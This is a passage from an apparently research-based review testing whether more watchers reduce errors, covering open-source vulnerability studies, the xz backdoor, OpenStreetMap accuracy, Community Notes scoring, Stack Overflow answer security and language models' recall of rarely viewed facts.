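AI could also help to check small editions, as ChatGPT helped Bayer to find errors in English articles, but it may be less reliable in other languages. Burkert and colleagues tested whether models could judge if sentences were grammatical. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Linguists had picked sentences that were hard for models, so the score on ordinary text should be higher. But the models tended to err by accepting ungrammatical sentences, which makes them less suited to finding articles like those in the Scots and Greenlandic editions.

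## Bugs and reviewers in open-source software

Language models learn to write programs from public code, so bugs in that code are also errors in training data. Open-source projects save each change as a commit, with its date and author, and many also record who approved it. Wikipedia records who changed a page, but not who read it and found nothing wrong. A known security flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Once a flaw is fixed, researchers can trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced it.

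Most tests of Linus's law on code count vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. Anyone can run into an ordinary bug when a program crashes, but Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues point out in *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* that users don't generally stumble on a vulnerability while browsing the web. This makes vulnerabilities a hard case for the law. The evidence concerns the first premise, that errors last longer where fewer people watch, although several of the studies count errors without measuring how long they last.

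### Files that many developers changed

In *Secure open source collaboration* (2009), Meneely and Williams tested the law on Red Hat's distribution of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2010 they added Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, and the programming language PHP. Meneely's dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the results for all three.

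For each project, the researchers chose a release at least three years old, so that people had time to find its flaws. They counted how many developers had changed each file in the 16 to 24 months before the release, then checked whether anyone had later reported a vulnerability in that file.

| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 557 | 84 | 19 |
| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
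| Files with a known vulnerability | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers per vulnerable file | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers per other file | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |

In all three projects, the vulnerable files had more developers than the others. In the kernel, 44.4 percent of the files changed by nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with 2.9 percent of the rest, though the study's totals suggest that the second figure should be nearer 2.5 percent. But only about 60 files had that many developers, and they included less than a tenth of the vulnerable files.

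Vulnerable files were also more likely to connect separate groups of developers. The researchers treated two developers as linked if they had changed the same file within a month, and gave a file a high score if it joined groups that otherwise had little contact. Vulnerable kernel files had an average score of 124, compared with 18 for the others. These developers were writing the code as well as watching it, and developers who don't talk to each other can easily break each other's work, even though coming from separate groups ought to make them more independent as watchers.

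*Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) infers from the kernel result that collaboration itself creates vulnerabilities. The data can't show this, because the vulnerable files also differed from the others in other ways. Each change to a file can introduce a mistake, and vulnerable kernel files had 14.2 changes on average, compared with 4.0 for the others. That is 3.5 times as many changes, while the vulnerable files had only 2.3 times as many developers.

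### Reviewers instead of authors

A developer who edits a file hasn't necessarily reviewed the rest of it. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size.

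Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable. The most likely explanation is that teams ask more people to review risky changes, just as seriously ill patients see more doctors. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on fixing vulnerabilities. In the simple model of correction, a few reviewers with a high chance of noticing a flaw can be more effective than many with a low chance.

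Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019), in *Linus's Law*, looked for flaws in GitHub projects using static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. In seven popular Java projects, files with more developers tended to have more flaws. In almost 100 Python projects, the researchers found no correlation between flaws and the number of forks, which are copies of a project that people make to work on separately. A fork is weak evidence that anybody read the code, so we can learn little about watchers from the Python result.

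Comparisons of popular and unpopular projects give the law some support. But popularity reflects attention more than oversight. It is often measured in GitHub stars, which some developers also use to choose training data.

### Why well-watched code can look worse

Bug hunters prefer important software, so they find more of its flaws. Suppose a famous file has 10 vulnerabilities and people find 8, while an obscure file has 20 and people find 2. The famous file would look four times as bad in the records, although it started with half as many flaws. After the repairs, a snapshot would contain 2 flaws from the famous file and 18 from the obscure one. Linus's law could therefore be true of both files even if the records showed the pattern that Meneely and Williams found.

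Favato's static analysis avoids this bias because the tools check every file the same way, but it doesn't remove the others. A complicated file needs more work from more people and is easier to get wrong. To separate these effects, a project could randomly assign one reviewer to some changes and three to others, then have the same outside inspectors check all the code.

Counting a file's developers also leaves out most of the people who find vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues collected the names of 2,193 people and organisations that had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, PHP, the Apache web server and Mozilla's programs, including Firefox. Only 35 percent of these reporters had ever contributed code to the project they reported on.

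About 80 percent of the reports came from 20 percent of the reporters, though first-time reporters still supplied a significant share every year. The most productive reporters also specialised in certain projects and kinds of flaw, a sort of variety that Raymond expected to help. A large crowd and a few dedicated specialists both seem to matter, but counting who edited a file doesn't measure either.

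Watchers may also arrive late. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) describes a programmer who posted a change to the Linux kernel and received corrections before deciding how to test it. The book warns, however, that many people don't test kernel code until it reaches the main version, and others wait until a distributor has packaged it. It also asks how many of the supposed eyeballs will look at a given piece of code, and how many will belong to people experienced enough to find its bugs.

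### Important packages that get too little work

Volunteers choose their own tasks, and these aren't always the ones users most need done. As a result, the quality of some software ranks well below its importance, which Kaylea Champion and Benjamin Mako Hill, researchers at the University of Washington, call underproduction. *Detecting At-Risk Software Infrastructure*, from the Community Data Science group, describes how they measured it in Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of packages.

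They ranked 21,902 packages by importance, based on a survey of which ones people had installed, and by quality, based on how quickly maintainers had dealt with 461,656 reported bugs. If effort went where users needed it, the two rankings would match. A package that ranks 100th in importance but 10,000th in quality is badly underproduced. They estimated that at least 4,327 packages, about a fifth, were underproduced. Many of the worst were desktop components, which have many users and bugs that arise when programs have to work together.

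The method measures how neglected packages are relative to each other, so the rankings would stay the same if every package's bugs took twice as long to fix. Because it uses reported bugs, it measures how quickly people fix known bugs and can't show how many remain unnoticed.

A later study, *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024), found that packages with more contributors were more likely to be underproduced, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Each additional person who had uploaded a version of a package was associated with 19.7 percent higher odds of underproduction, after adjusting for the package's age, programming language and other factors. If a package had a 20 percent chance of being underproduced, one more uploader would mean a 23 percent chance, and five more would mean 38 percent.

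This doesn't show that a new contributor makes a package worse. Importance is half of the definition of underproduction, and important packages probably attract more contributors, so part of the association may come from the measure itself. The count also covers a package's whole recorded history, so five successive maintainers count as five even if the package never had more than one at a time.

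The people who worked on bugs in underproduced packages tended to be well connected in Debian, which led Champion and Hill to suggest that the project's central people were spread too thin. A maintainer who looks after 30 packages can't check each one as often as someone who looks after only one. They think a package may do best with a dedicated person who works on little else, and they advise supporting such people rather than just recruiting more people to look at the code.

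### How long vulnerabilities last

Few of these studies measure survival time, which the first premise is about. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated it for 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 large projects by tracing the repaired code back to earlier commits. They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had worked out by hand. Individual estimates were often off by more than a year, but the errors largely cancelled out, and the average estimate was 117 days too long.

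The average vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or about four years, with large differences between projects.

| Project | Average lifetime of a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 years |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 3.0 years |
| Firefox (browser) | 3.7 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 years |
| Tcpdump (network tool) | 8.7 years |

Vulnerability lifetimes also followed the overall age of a project's code. A project that frequently rewrites its code has few old lines, so it can't have many old vulnerabilities, however many people are watching. Chromium's position may therefore not be due only to Google's money and staff.

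The vulnerabilities' lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, which means the correction rate hardly changed with age. At the average rate, people fixed about 22 percent of the remaining vulnerabilities each year. The correction rate for hoaxes and vandalism on Wikipedia, by contrast, falls steeply with age. Perhaps bug hunters search old code as readily as new, while Wikipedia's patrollers concentrate on recent edits. The fit covers only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so it could miss a group of flaws that are very hard to find.

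Bugs take far longer to notice than to fix, as with retracted papers on Wikipedia. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimates that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks and then takes 4.4 weeks to fix. The first figure is probably too high, because the method counts every version that a fix might apply to. Even if the true figure were half that, detection would account for 96 percent of the total time. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) puts the average lifetime of 549 Android vulnerabilities between 2.4 and 3.7 years.

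Fixing a flaw in the main version of a program doesn't remove it from older versions. The Linux project maintains several older versions of its kernel, and *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) followed 6,464 vulnerabilities through six of them. Developers fixed newer versions sooner, while older ones kept unresolved flaws. A flaw's official severity made almost no difference to how quickly they fixed it. Training data that includes old versions can therefore contain mistakes that developers have already corrected in the current one.

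### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read data from a server's memory. Champion and Hill quote estimates that 24 to 55 percent of the most visited websites were vulnerable and that repairs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone could have read the code, but few people worked on OpenSSL and it had very little funding. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said that people hadn't really been looking at the code in that year's major open-source flaws.

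Heartbleed, a bug notorious for the damage it could do, had been in OpenSSL's code for just over two years when it was discovered. The average OpenSSL vulnerability lasted seven years.

While OpenSSL had too few watchers, XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, gained one who turned out to be an attacker. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained XZ Utils largely alone. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes, while other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor, hidden code that could let the attacker run commands on other people's machines.

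The number of maintainers rose from one to two just as the project became much less safe. The accounts that pressured Collin may have been sockpuppets, like those in the Croatian Wikipedia's elections. Reviewers couldn't have understood the attack from the public repository alone, because the attacker had put one necessary part only in the packaged release.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor in xz on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release and before it had reached the stable versions of most major Linux systems. He had noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. Someone who reviewed only the repository could easily have missed the backdoor.

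### AI as a new watcher

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search for vulnerabilities. At the launch, Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

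People had studied OpenBSD closely. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, had concluded from its vulnerabilities between 1998 and 2020 that it had become more secure. The old flaw was there for nearly all of that period, but their data couldn't include it because it wasn't yet known. The average vulnerability in FFmpeg lasted three years. If flaws there were found and fixed at a constant rate, only about one in 200 would remain undiscovered after 16 years. Either this bug lasted that long by unusual chance, or some flaws are much harder for people and older tools to find. Anthropic chose both examples because they were striking, so they don't show how old its findings typically are.

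The number of vulnerabilities found is better evidence of how much reviewers had missed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures from 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 and knew of 97 patches. Between those dates, Anthropic disclosed about 149 vulnerabilities a week, while projects patched about 23. The share with a known patch rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled to about 4,460.

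*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, criticizes the results by comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. The comparison is misleading because Anthropic had reported only about 13 percent of that many findings to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Both numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists fewer fixes than Anthropic's dashboard. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software.

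VulnCheck's point about false alarms is stronger. Anthropic also offers OSS Scanner, a service that sends a model's reports to projects without a human check. Of 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Someone had to investigate each of the 19 rejected reports.

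Most of the delay now comes after possible bugs are found. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026). A maintainer then has to reproduce the problem, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

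Repairs were often slow even before AI added to the number of bugs waiting to be fixed. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4 percent remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure. Some flaws are in software that is hard to update, such as the software that runs critical infrastructure, and others require a change to a shared technical standard.

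Models may be good at finding bugs without being independent of each other. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. For this reason, from January 2027 the company will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws. In capture–recapture terms, such overlap could mean either that few bugs remain or that the models miss the same hard ones.

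New tools don't always shorten the lifetimes of flaws quickly. Fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, came into wide use around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to raise the average age of the flaws people fixed at first, by exposing old ones, and then to lower it, but saw neither effect in the Linux kernel. AI could still cause such an initial rise, so an increase in recorded lifetimes over the next few years wouldn't mean that software was getting worse.

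AI could also provide the fair test of Linus's law that the earlier studies lacked. A researcher could run one model, with the same time and budget per line, on files that many people had reviewed and on equally complex files that few had. The flaw counts would then no longer depend on human bug hunters' preference for famous projects. If the model found fewer remaining flaws in the well-reviewed files, the reviewers had probably helped reduce them.

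## Volunteer maps, Community Notes and rated answers

Researchers can check the volunteer-drawn OpenStreetMap against maps from national mapping agencies to see whether places with more mappers have smaller errors. There is no comparably complete record of the bugs in a program. Social media posts and programming answers are also harder to check than roads, but researchers have compared the crowd's verdicts on them with outside judgements.

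### Where extra mappers stop helping

In 2010 Muki Haklay and colleagues counted OpenStreetMap's contributors per square kilometre in England and measured how far its roads lay from those of the Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency. Haklay put the average gap at about 6 metres. Accuracy improved as the number of contributors rose, then levelled off.

Later papers disagree slightly about where accuracy levels off. Goodchild and Li, in *Assuring the Quality of Volunteered Geographic Information*, report no further improvement beyond 13 editors. Mashhadi, Quattrone and colleagues (2012), in *On the Accuracy of Urban Crowd-Sourcing for Maintaining Large-Scale Geospatial Databases*, report that high accuracy takes at least 15 contributors per square kilometre. Both could be right, since a place with 15 contributors is already past the point where accuracy would level off at 13.

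Yamashita, Seto and colleagues (2019), in *VGI contributors' awareness of geographic information quality*, describe the same result as a weak positive relationship that was not statistically significant. A curve that levels off can look weak in a test for steady improvement, especially when places with equal numbers of mappers vary as widely as these did. Neither 13 nor 15 should be treated as a precise threshold. The simulated map described earlier can't confirm the curve because its makers tuned it to fit.

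Mashhadi and colleagues report that studies in France, Germany and Switzerland agree with the English result. The French study also found that areas with more than three contributors per square kilometre had up to a hundred times as many contributions as areas with one. The improvement may therefore be due as much to extra hours of work as to extra people checking the map.

Shared sources could explain why it stops. Goodchild and Li point out that when a satellite image is out of position, every point that people trace from it inherits the shift. Suppose each mapper's own tracing is typically off by 10 metres in a random direction, and the image they all use is off by 5 metres. If the map showed the average of n tracings, its typical error would be

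√(5² + 10²/n)

The error is 11.2 metres with one mapper, 6.7 with five, 5.6 with 15 and 5.1 with 100. Going from 15 mappers to 100 reduces it by only half a metre, but one person with a correctly placed image could remove the shared error. OpenStreetMap keeps one position instead of averaging, so the real curve will differ, but a shared source would still limit its accuracy.

Knowing about accuracy standards didn't visibly help either. Yamashita and colleagues surveyed OpenStreetMap users in Japan and examined the areas where seven contributors did most of their mapping. Depending on the area, between 6 and 35 percent of the official road length lay within half a metre of a road on OpenStreetMap. The areas of the five contributors who knew about positional accuracy as a quality standard did no better than those of the other two, though seven people are far too few to rule out a difference.

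All these results concern the position of roads, not the accuracy of names. Goodchild and Li describe a naming error on Wikimapia, a site where volunteers label places on a map. In 2009 someone labelled a golf course in Goleta, California, as the Glen Annie Golf Club, which is about 2 kilometres further north. The entry mentioned rolling foothills and views of the Pacific, neither of which the labelled course has. The error was still there when Goodchild and Li wrote their paper, although a second entry had appeared in the right place in late 2011, perhaps because they had been drawing attention to the mistake.

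Goleta is fairly densely populated, so many people could have seen the label, but Goodchild and Li suspect that few of them knew the local golf courses well enough to object. Wikimapia also rewarded people mainly for adding places, not for correcting them. The person who added this one had made more than 40,000 contributions, which may have discouraged challenges. Goodchild and Li expect Linus's law to work better for prominent facts than for obscure ones, even when the obscure facts are about busy places.

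### Five good volunteers against fourteen

Many projects ask several people the same question and keep the most common answer, instead of letting one person correct the others. Foody, See and colleagues (2015) point out in *Accurate Attribute Mapping from Volunteered Geographic Information* that when only one volunteer is correct, the majority outvotes that volunteer.

They tested this with 299 satellite images, which 65 volunteers sorted into ten types of land cover, such as cultivated land. Three experts agreed on the right answers. The volunteers' accuracy varied widely, and the number of images they labelled did not predict it well. Among those who labelled the most images, accuracy on cultivated land ranged from 14 to 97 percent.

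Foody and colleagues then looked for the good volunteers without using the experts' answers. Their method, a latent class model, treats the true label x of each image as unknown. It gives the probability of the labels y₁ to y_T from T volunteers as

P(y₁, …, y_T) = Σₓ P(x) × P(y₁|x) × … × P(y_T|x)

A computer searches for the values that make the observed labels most likely. Each P(y|x) estimates how often a volunteer gives label y when the true label is x. In effect, volunteers who usually agree with other reliable volunteers are rated as reliable.

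They applied this to 14 volunteers who had labelled all of the first 199 images. They ranked the volunteers on the first 99 images, then labelled each of the next 100 by majority vote among the best one, three, five and so on.

| Volunteers | Cultivated land labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Best one | 85.71% |
| Best three | 89.29% |
| Best five | 92.86% |
| All 14 | 85.71% |

All 14 volunteers together did no better than the best one alone. But the differences are small. The percentages correspond to 24, 25 and 26 correct out of 28 images, so the best five beat the whole group by two images. The gap between individuals is much clearer, since the lowest-ranked volunteer got only two images right.

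A large crowd was still useful for finding the good volunteers. When Foody and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the five most active volunteers from only those volunteers' labels, the estimates were almost unrelated to their true accuracy. With ten volunteers in the model, the estimates explained 82 percent of the variation in true accuracy, and with all 65 they explained 94 percent. A project could therefore start with many volunteers and then rely on a few good ones.

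However, multiplying the probabilities together assumes that the volunteers' mistakes are independent, meaning that for a given true label, one volunteer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If most of the group mistakes natural grassland for crops, the model can label it as crops and lower its accuracy estimates for the volunteers who were right.

### How Community Notes discounts allies

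X, formerly Twitter, tries to deal with shared opinions directly in Community Notes, which began as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority decided which notes were helpful until early March 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Since then, a note has needed helpful ratings from people with different points of view.

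X doesn't ask raters for their politics. It infers their viewpoints from their past ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful, 0 means not helpful and 0.5 is in between:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average and i_u is the rater's generosity, which is high for someone who likes most notes. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line of disagreement. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for generosity and viewpoint.

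Every hour, a program fits these numbers to the whole record of about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. To appear under a post, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several smaller tests. X can change a note's status for two weeks, after which the status is permanent.

If 50 people on one side like a note and 50 on the other dislike it, the model can fit their ratings by placing the note firmly on the first side, so i_n stays low. If both sides like the note, no position on the line fits the ratings, because any position that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other. The model then has to raise i_n. It also penalises a large i_n five times as heavily as a large f, so it attributes support to viewpoint where possible.

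A hundred allies could therefore win a majority vote, but they could not prevail under this rule. The rule is meant to measure raters' independence rather than their number, much as the formula for the effective number of raters discounts people whose errors are correlated.

But the model measures only political independence, or independence on whatever else its line captures. People who disagree about taxes may have read the same false story about a vaccine. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one line to avoid fitting the model to noise and expects to add more as its data grow. The paper fits a version with two lines to test whether one is enough. More lines would separate more kinds of opinion but still wouldn't detect a mistake that everybody shares.

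People can also fake disagreement by rating like one side for months, then helping a note from the other side look widely supported. Laprevotte cites a study in which strategically placed accounts manipulated the system this way, and simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could block helpful notes they targeted.

### The number of ratings a note needs

The penalty on i_n also makes the result depend on how many people rate a note. Let r̄ be the average amount by which a note's ratings exceed what the model predicts from its raters' generosity and viewpoints. Laprevotte shows that, with k ratings,

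i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

It is as if every note started with nine ratings that added nothing. A better note needs fewer real ratings to overcome them.

| Average excess, r̄ | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | No number is enough |

This keeps X from publishing a note just because a handful of people happened to like it. It also means that a rating higher than the model predicts can make a note fail. A note with 36 ratings and an average excess of 0.50 just passes, but if one more person rates it 0.2 above the prediction, its i_n falls to 0.396 and it fails.

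Laprevotte rebuilt the main model and examined 529,847 notes that passed every other test but had too low an i_n. About a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Few were likely to get more, since 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 69 percent received none after the third. The rebuilt model matches X's own only moderately well, and later raters might have liked the notes less than early raters did. Still, many notes seem to fail because too few people looked at them rather than because anyone objected.

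To see whether waiting for ratings improves quality, Laprevotte tested another rule on notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule counts support, opposition and the number of raters on each side as evidence. It publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X published earlier. The note must also still qualify after one extra hostile rating, and no rejected note may have stronger evidence.

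This rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. X sometimes asks users to rate notes at random, so that the ratings don't rely on people who sought out the topic. Of these ratings, 85.8 percent were favourable for the added notes, compared with 86.5 percent for notes that only X's rule published. Making the new rule stricter, by requiring a note to match 50 earlier notes instead of two, cut the additions from 50,002 to 13,632 but barely changed the percentage of favourable ratings for the added notes.

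Later ratings removed some weaker notes. About a third of the notes that the rule published early would have failed on the ratings they had by the time their status became permanent. The 22,351 additions that passed at that point had 91.0 percent favourable ratings, about the same as X's published notes overall. More ratings therefore help, but waiting for them delays publication and means that some good notes never appear.

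### Few notes, mostly late

X published about 11 percent of the notes in Laprevotte's test period. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that the proportion had been broadly falling since May 2024. Meta, which adopted X's published method in 2025 for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has shown only 6 percent of proposed notes. Laprevotte takes that figure from a March 2026 assessment by Meta's Oversight Board and also reports its conclusion that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate for Meta to extend it to more countries.

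Rejecting notes may also reduce the number of people who write them. Writers whose first note appears are far more likely to write another, and the publication rule rejects nine notes in ten.

Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The study checked the notes against expert knowledge rather than more opinion, but good sources on vaccines are easy to find, so the result may not carry over to a dispute about what a politician meant.

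Notes also reduce sharing when people see them. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that they cut reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent. But notes appeared on average 26 hours after the post, and roughly 80 percent of the post's engagement had usually taken place by then. If a note halves the remaining sharing, it prevents only about a tenth of the total. For 91 percent of posts with a proposed note, no note ever appears. If those posts were as popular as the others, notes would prevent about 1 percent of all sharing of posts with proposed notes. This is consistent with another study Laprevotte cites, which found that introducing notes did little to reduce engagement with misinformation across the site.

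Even a successful note leaves the post's text unchanged, so a program that collects posts without their notes would collect a false claim as its author wrote it. The people who rate notes aren't full watchers in the sense used here, because they can attach a warning to an error but can't remove it.

AI has made the shortage of ratings worse. Since July 2025, X has let outside users run AI programs that write notes, which human volunteers rate like any others. Suppose AI doubles the number of notes while the number of ratings stays the same. A note that would have received 50 ratings now gets 25. If its average excess is 0.50, it needs 36 ratings to appear, so it is no longer shown, even though raters' opinions of it are the same.

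The same arithmetic should make published notes rarer in languages with few raters. Under the main formula, a Danish note needs as many ratings as an equally good English one, but far fewer people can read it. Raters in a small language may also mostly share one viewpoint, leaving too few with the opposing view to show agreement between the two sides. X also uses other scoring models, including a newer one that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so the disadvantage may be smaller than it would be under the main formula alone.

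### Insecure answers with higher scores

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, scores answers more simply, by subtracting users' downvotes from their upvotes. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Mengsu Chen, Felix Fischer and colleagues compared these scores with the security of the code. They classified 1,429 answers containing security-related code and found 785 secure and 644 insecure.

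The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. They also had about twice as many views, 36,508 against 18,713. Even among answers from highly reputable users, 34 percent were insecure.

Age could explain part of this, because older answers have had more time to collect votes and views and may recommend methods that were acceptable at the time. Views alone don't explain the difference, since the insecure answers scored about 0.38 points per thousand views and the secure ones about 0.27. Whatever the cause, someone choosing answers by score would have tended to pick the insecure ones.

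Votes were no better at identifying ordinary mistakes. In 2018 Tianyi Zhang and colleagues checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts for code that used programming libraries in ways that could cause crashes or other faults. About 31 percent had a possible problem, and accepted or upvoted answers were not necessarily more reliable than the others. Their program compared each post with common practice in public code, so some of its warnings will have been false alarms, but it applied the same test to popular and unpopular posts.

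Such a mistake can last for years in plain view. In 2010 the programmer Andreas Lundblad posted a few lines of Java that turn a file size in bytes into a readable figure. Researchers later found that it was the most copied Java answer on the site and appeared in more than 6,000 GitHub projects. In 2019 Lundblad reported that the code was wrong. For example, it displayed 999,999 bytes as "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". Lundblad corrected the answer, but this did not change the existing copies.

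### Approval and verification

The people who voted for Lundblad's answer had good reason to, since they needed to display a file size and the code displayed it. A vote records approval, which here means that the voter found the answer useful. Verification means checking the answer against something that could show it to be wrong, such as a test with unusual file sizes or a list of known attacks. Insecure code often works perfectly until somebody attacks it, so a voter who only runs it has no reason to complain.

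Adding voters doesn't fix this. Suppose 5 percent of voters check an answer's security and the rest upvote whatever works at the first attempt. An insecure answer works for everyone, but a secure one is more complicated, and half of those who don't check security fail to get it running and don't vote. With 200 voters, the insecure answer gets 190 upvotes and 10 downvotes, for a score of 180, while the secure one scores 105. With 2,000 voters, the scores are 1,800 and 1,050. The larger crowd makes the insecure answer look more reliable, and some developers choose training text by its votes.

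Community Notes also collects approval, since its raters say whether a note is helpful. Its rule removes one common reason for approving a false note, that it suits the rater's side. *Community Notes* (2025) cites research that found that notes that pass tend to be accurate in at least some domains. But a note can please both sides and still be wrong. The random ratings in Laprevotte's test can't show how often this happens, because they measure helpfulness too.

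The relation between crowd size and quality therefore depends on what each additional person does. Road accuracy rises with the first dozen or so mappers and then flattens, because each can correct the last one's work until only small or shared errors are left. Community Notes has a threshold because its formula contains one, and the number of ratings a note needs depends on how good it is. On Stack Overflow, more approval didn't mean safer code. Before using any of these counts, a developer would have to find out whether the people counted had checked the map against the road, the note against its source or the code against attacks, or had only said they liked it.

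## Are models less accurate on little-watched topics, and why

The third premise of the claim is that models learn the errors in their training data. If they do, they should be less accurate on topics that few people watch. Tests show lower accuracy on topics that few people read or write about, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. But these topics usually have little text as well as few watchers, so the low accuracy has two possible causes. A model may have seen a fact too rarely to learn it (rarity), or it may have learned from text that was wrong (corruption).

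### Early tests with document counts and page views

Long-tail knowledge consists of facts that few training documents mention. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in a large trivia set. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when around 10 documents were relevant, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 were.

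The counts were rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 counted documents, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the number of documents itself affects accuracy.

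Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views instead. They wrote 14,000 questions and compared models of different sizes. GPT-3 answered 35 percent correctly, ten points more than the much smaller GPT-Neo 20B. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, GPT-3 scored 19 percent and GPT-Neo 16 percent, so the larger model's advantage was mostly on popular subjects. Accuracy hardly depended on views for questions about a subject's country, apparently because the country can often be guessed from the name.

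Both teams also gave models a passage to read with the question. With one retrieved paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the larger GPT-3 on the least-viewed subjects. On popular subjects, retrieved text sometimes misled the larger models. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, GPT-Neo models became most accurate on the rarest facts, as people were.

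### Newer models store rare facts but often fail to recall them

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that point and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To find out whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the text and required mostly correct answers to all four. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

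| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled when the model reasons first | 83.4% | 95.9% |

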